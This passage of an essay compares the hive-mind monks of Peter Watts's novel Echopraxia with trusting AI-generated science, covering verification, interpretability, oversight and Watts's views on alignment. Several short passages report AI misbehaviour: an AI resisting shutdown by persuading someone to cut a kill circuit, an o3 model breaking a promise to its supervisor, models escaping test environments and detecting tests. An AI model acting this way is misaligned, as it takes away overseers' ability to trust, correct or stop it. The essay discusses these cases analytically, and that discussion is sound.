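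Automatic checkers are improving quickly, though. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how many errors AI models could find in policy research. The first reasoning models found about 30 per cent, and eighteen months later the best model found 99 per cent on the part of the benchmark with one error at a time. This is strong evidence against the view that checking will never keep up with machine-written research. Better checkers help less with omissions, since a checker given only the finished paper can't count training runs that the paper doesn't mention. People also need grounds to trust a checker whose reasoning they can't follow.

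### The feeling of understanding

A good translation also risks making readers think they understand the original when they don't. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett describe three such illusions in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), an early and influential statement of this worry. Scientists may think they understand a subject more deeply than they do. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also think the tools have no point of view, though the tools inherit one from their data and developers. The result could be a science in which "we produce more but understand less."

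Messeri and Crockett don't want to ban AI from research. They draw on experiments in which people trusted AI more for tasks that seemed objective, difficult and laborious, as scientific work does. Those experiments measured trust, so they don't establish that scientists who use AI have come to understand less. But their prediction that better tools wouldn't solve the problem has held up reasonably well. The models in Epoch AI's test were far more capable than any available in 2024, and they still wrote accounts that would mislead a trusting reader.

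Later writers have moved from scientists who misjudge their own understanding to results that scientists may be unable to understand at all. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, published in February 2026, distinguishes machines whose workings are obscure from machines whose output is obscure, such as AI-designed computer chips that human engineers can't understand. A researcher at a leading AI company goes further in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and imagines a model that does its best to explain itself and still fails, as anyone would who tried to explain today's language models to a ten-year-old. Even a perfectly honest translator wouldn't help in that case.

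Eric Horvitz and Robert West responded to this prospect in a 2026 editorial in *Science*, which Pettersen (2026) discusses at length in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*. They warn that without sustained work to keep AI intelligible, people may end up dependent on systems they can neither understand nor guide. They also describe a lopsided relationship in which systems learn what people want, and the fears and need for belonging behind those wants, while people understand the systems less and less. Something very close to this happens to Moore, who can't say what the monks want even though they know exactly what he wants.

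Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, is the obvious remedy, and it has had some success. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points to work on the chess program AlphaZero, in which researchers extracted new chess concepts and taught them to grandmasters. So people can learn some ideas that were at first beyond them. But this may not always work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) considers the possibility that models form stable concepts that don't map cleanly onto human ones, and asks how people should act if they can verify and control a system before they fully understand it.

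### The cost of refusing

Lutterodt responds to the cancelled licence with "Your loss", and she has a point. An army that gives up the monks' encryption has to use something weaker, which its other enemies may be able to read. Refusing a result means relying on the alternative, so it can be riskier than it feels.

Moore's suspicion also can't be settled by anything the monks do, because good behaviour may be a trick and a victory may be a defeat. By that reasoning, the only way to be safe from the monks is to kill them. Frightened baselines in the military reach roughly this conclusion in *Echopraxia* when they release the engineered disease. Oversight means being able to judge, correct or stop what a more capable system does. The baselines could stop the monks, more or less, but they had no way to judge whether they should. The attack made their position worse, because the surviving monks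 fled into space and faked their own deaths, which left nobody on Earth overseeing them. If Valerie staged the battle at the monastery to provoke this panic, as one reader believes, then she exploited the baselines' distrust just as the monks had exploited Moore's hope.

People can withhold trust from a mind they can't follow and still use some of its results. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests that an inability to understand an advanced AI may itself be useful information. It can help people decide how much to stake on a result. The record of the illustrative source can shift the odds by at most 10 to 1, so someone who began at even odds would still have to allow about one chance in eleven that the source was hostile. That risk is tolerable for a protein that a laboratory will test before anyone takes it, but much too high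 for the encryption that protects an entire army.

By that standard, Moore was right to be wary of the encryption, even though it had worked well for ten years. But he staked everything on the signal, which had no track record and which he had agreed not to show to anyone who could check it.

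## How the novel has been applied to AI, and where the comparison fails

Almost nobody writing about AI has used the Bicamerals, though Moore's two decisions would make a good case study for an essay on trusting AI. *Hive and Distributed Mind* (Matthews, 2023) surveys linked minds in fiction from the 1930s onwards, but its only Watts example is "The Things", a short story told by an alien that absorbs its victims.

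Watts doesn't describe *Echopraxia* as a book about AI. In *God Is A Virus*, he told the curator Hans Ulrich Obrist that it had turned into a rumination on science versus religion, with less focus than *Blindsight*. The question behind it was what evidence could convince a sceptic that God exists. Watts couldn't think of any that a sceptic couldn't explain away. If God's name appeared in the sky, someone might have hired a plane or hacked the sceptic's eyes. Moore has much the same difficulty with the monks.

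People discussing AI bring up Watts's *Blindsight* rather than *Echopraxia*. Classics of Science Fiction's *Blindsight by Peter Watts* (2026), for example, discusses it alongside ChatGPT and John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following rules, without understanding them. The post treats intelligence and awareness as separate. Whether a machine is aware is a question about what goes on inside it, whereas the Bicamerals raise a question about the people outside it. The monks may understand their physics perfectly well, but their customers don't. Similarly, people could settle whether a model is conscious and still not know whether its proof was right.

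### What Watts thinks about AI

In *Peter Watts*, an interview that seems to date from about 2025, a member of John Knych's book club asked Watts about language models. He answered with an example from his first novel, *Starfish* (1999), in which people use conditioning to train "head cheeses", slabs of cultured neurons whose internal logic nobody can read. One runs the ventilation in the London Underground. Its trainers think it has learned to turn up the fans when passengers get off a train, but it has actually learned to watch a clock on the wall. When vandals smash the clock, the fans stay off and people suffocate.

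The head cheese is closer to a trained AI system than anything the monks do. It fails in the same way as the model that predicted planetary orbits without learning the law of gravity. The head cheese worked perfectly until the clock broke. More days of normal service wouldn't have exposed the fault, but covering the clock for an afternoon would have.

In *Blindsight*, Watts wrote that pattern matching doesn't equal comprehension. He is less sure now, because nobody can say what comprehension is, and he thinks people who insist that language models lack it sound defensive. He also says he is no expert, since his doctorate was on harbour seals, and compares his successful predictions to darts thrown over his shoulder. Some of his remarks do show a lack of expertise. For example, he has described language models as a 1980s design with vastly more computing power, which leaves out the transformer,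 invented in 2017.

Watts has thought harder about hive minds. In an interview with Lightspeed, he made Lutterodt's point that brains with a fast enough connection would become a single self, but he was less cheerful about it, saying that each original person might sink "from soul down to mere subroutine." He had been thinking about this when he joined a series of online meetings between science-fiction writers and leading researchers. Watts knew from an old issue of *Wired* about a neurological phenomenon that could have had catastrophic implications for one researcher's work, but the researcher had never heard of it.

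In *First Contact, Consciousness, and Artificial Intelligence*, McLaughlin (2024) asked Watts about alignment, the problem of getting a very capable AI to share its makers' aims. Watts accepts the standard argument for worry. Almost any task is easier with more control over the world, and an AI has a reason to stay on because it can't finish its task once it is switched off. A bomb under its hard drive wouldn't help much, because the AI could talk someone across the city into cutting the circuit.

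But he doubts that it would want to. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI ordered to maximise paperclip production turns everything into paperclips. Watts objects that a machine cleverer than people would know that its boss didn't mean that. This is true, but knowing what someone meant isn't the same as caring about it. The version of o3 that broke its promise to a supervisor, for example, presumably understood the promise.

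Watts guesses that an AI trained on the whole internet would have no motives and would behave roughly like an average person. He still wants people to test this in a simulated environment first, because a low chance of disaster can be too high, as in Russian roulette. Testing first is sensible but has limits, because research models have since got out of their test environments and some models detect when they are being tested.

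He has also reconsidered whether a conscious machine must want to survive. He used to think it needn't, because animals get that drive from evolution. Mark Solms's book *The Hidden Spring* made him consider that if consciousness consists of feelings, and feelings signal needs, then nothing can become conscious unless it already wants to survive. He isn't convinced that Solms is right, but he told Obrist that he'd had to discard large parts of his earlier work. He advised McLaughlin against making conscious AIs. But by his own argument about unfinished tasks, an unconscious AI would also have a reason to resist being switched off.

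### The novel's own AIs

*Echopraxia* contains AIs that outgrow their makers, but they stay in the background. The details here come from a fan's paraphrase on TV Tropes, so the wording may not be exact. Brüks's wife was a "cloudkiller" who shut down AI networks that had become too clever. She came to believe that they were truly sapient, and quit soon afterwards. Brüks says that another class of AI "worried her" because it had advanced beyond sapience until its creators could no longer understand it.

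Baselines shut down networks that get too clever, but they give the Bicameral monks Nobel prizes, even though they don't understand the monks any better. Presumably it matters that the monks are people and that killing them would be murder. But when the military panics, it treats the monks much as the cloudkillers treated the networks.

### Where the monks differ from AI systems

The monks chose to join the Order, and they might be easier to trust than a machine because they began with human needs and knew what it was like to be baseline humans. But if Watts is right about linked brains, the people who volunteered aren't the ones making the decisions, so an initiate's good intentions are weak evidence of the hive's. An AI system never had a human life to start from, which makes its motives harder to trust at the beginning. They are easier to correct later, because its developers choose what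 to reward and can retrain it when they find a fault, though the rewards they choose can also teach it the wrong goals.

AI systems usually have owners, which makes them easier to oversee than the Bicameral monks. In *The Colonel*, Moore insists on having countermeasures ready before the attackers in Ecuador link their brains, because "There's no way to outthink the damn thing once it's engaged." A developer can follow this advice because it controls when a model runs and what the model can access. Nobody outside the Order has that power over the monks. But an AI company's customers have to trust both the model and the company, which makes money when people rely on its product.

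Developers can also copy a model. They can put one question to a thousand copies in slightly different forms, whereas nobody can rerun a monk's rapture to see whether it comes out the same way. Copying makes testing much easier, but a second opinion from a copy is less useful. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of error one time in ten. Three reviewers whose mistakes are independent will all miss it one time in a thousand. Three copies with exactly the same blind spot will all miss it one time in ten, because the second and third copies catch nothing that the first one missed.

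Researchers can also look inside a model, which no one in the novel can do to a monk. *New Understandings in Cognition* describes Anthropic's methods for mapping the steps of reasoning and planning inside Claude before it answers. Such methods make trust easier for people with access to the model, though access doesn't guarantee understanding. The Transmitter warns that neuroscientists who train large models on brain recordings may end up understanding neither the brain nor their model of it.

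The Order keeps most of its inventions to itself, while AI companies want to sell what they make. The Transmitter lists start-ups and projects inside Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI that are racing to automate discovery, especially discoveries with commercial potential. It is at least reassuring that anyone can understand a company's desire for revenue, whereas Moore can't work out what the monks want. Selling and publishing also expose results to outsiders, who found simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of seeing OpenAI's. But a company in a race has less reason to hold back something dangerous. Lutterodt's warning about owners who would release everything for one quarter's earnings was aimed at the owners of companies like these.

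Language is where the comparison breaks down most obviously. Pesce, in *Limits and Methods*, describes a contract that science has relied on for three and a half centuries, which is to show your work. The monks howl, and an acolyte takes notes. An AI system can write out its reasoning in plain English and answer questions about it, and in mathematics it can supply a machine-checked proof. (The monks may be less helpless than they seem. TV Tropes says that members of a hive can act as individuals and talk to lesser beings if they need to.)

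Plain language makes trust easier when readers can check what it says. When they can't, it may make them trust too much, as the write-ups in Epoch AI's test might have done. The Bicamerals' howling doesn't carry this risk, because nobody would mistake it for an explanation. Watts told McLaughlin that the synthesist in *Blindsight* was part popular-science writer, part science adviser and part automated proof assistant, because he transforms material that he doesn't understand. The comparison to a proof assistant overstates his abilities, because he can't check the material as a proof assistant does.

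Finally, the monks work alone and deliver results, while people still take part in much of AI science. Carter compares the present to a period in chess when humans and computers played best as partners. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers. As long as people share the work, at least some of them know how a result came about, which makes it easier to trust. Carter also uses chess to show how quickly that can change. OpenAI was already acting a little more like the monks when it released 722 manuscripts in one night.

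### What a story can show

Watts decided in advance that the monks were right about physics and that things would go badly for everyone. He told Knych's club that, left to himself, he builds characters "essentially like chess pieces" to illustrate parts of a problem. He once tried to write a story with a happy ending and says he just about vomited. Readers therefore shouldn't take the deaths aboard the *Crown of Thorns* as a forecast.

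Publishers also have a say in how a novel ends. In the original ending of *Starfish*, the heroine crawls out of the sea and dies on a beach, carrying a microbe that will apparently end the world. Watts told Obrist that he had to change this because it was too downbeat for American audiences. The published book stops as she is about to swim home, though the microbe is no less dangerous in this version.

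Other novelists have written about linked minds with much happier results. Matthews describes Theodore Sturgeon's *More Than Human* (1953), in which a group mind that has done terrible things reforms after gaining a new member to act as its conscience. In Ramez Naam's *Nexus*, monks trained in meditation merge into a single mind that the hero finds serene and clear. Counting the happy and unhappy endings wouldn't show how likely either outcome is, because the novelists chose them.

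Detail also makes a plot more convincing while making it less likely. If a story has six turns, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the chance that everything happens as told is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. *Echopraxia* has far more than six turns, and few of them are that likely. Some other disaster involving minds that people can't follow might still be quite probable, but we can't estimate that probability from the novel.

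A story can show that an outcome is conceivable, and sometimes that is enough to damage an argument. Anyone who claims that a long run of correct results proves a source's good intentions has to explain why the Order's correct results would prove that the Order means well. The example only has to be coherent, but even its coherence is open to question at the most important point, the monks' method. The reviewer for Strange Horizons complained that the novel repeatedly says the monks use faith and intuition but never shows it. Readers accept that the method works because Watts says it does, but nobody can give them that assurance about a real AI system.

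Fiction can also convey what it would be like to live among such minds. In *My Amazon review of Peter Watts's Blindsight*, Seliger notes that characters in *Echopraxia* keep having insights that readers understand only later, if at all, which puts readers in the same position as Brüks. This experience is useful preparation for thinking more slowly than everyone around you, but it doesn't show whether the faster minds can be trusted.

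An author also can't control which lesson people take from a story. Watts wrote *The 21 Second God*, a story in Lightspeed about a hive mind that goes wrong, as a warning about brain implants like those made by Neuralink. He says that a Neuralink co-founder liked it so much that she suggested they meet for coffee, and that the founder of a major AI company, who hopes to build a hive mind, loved it too.
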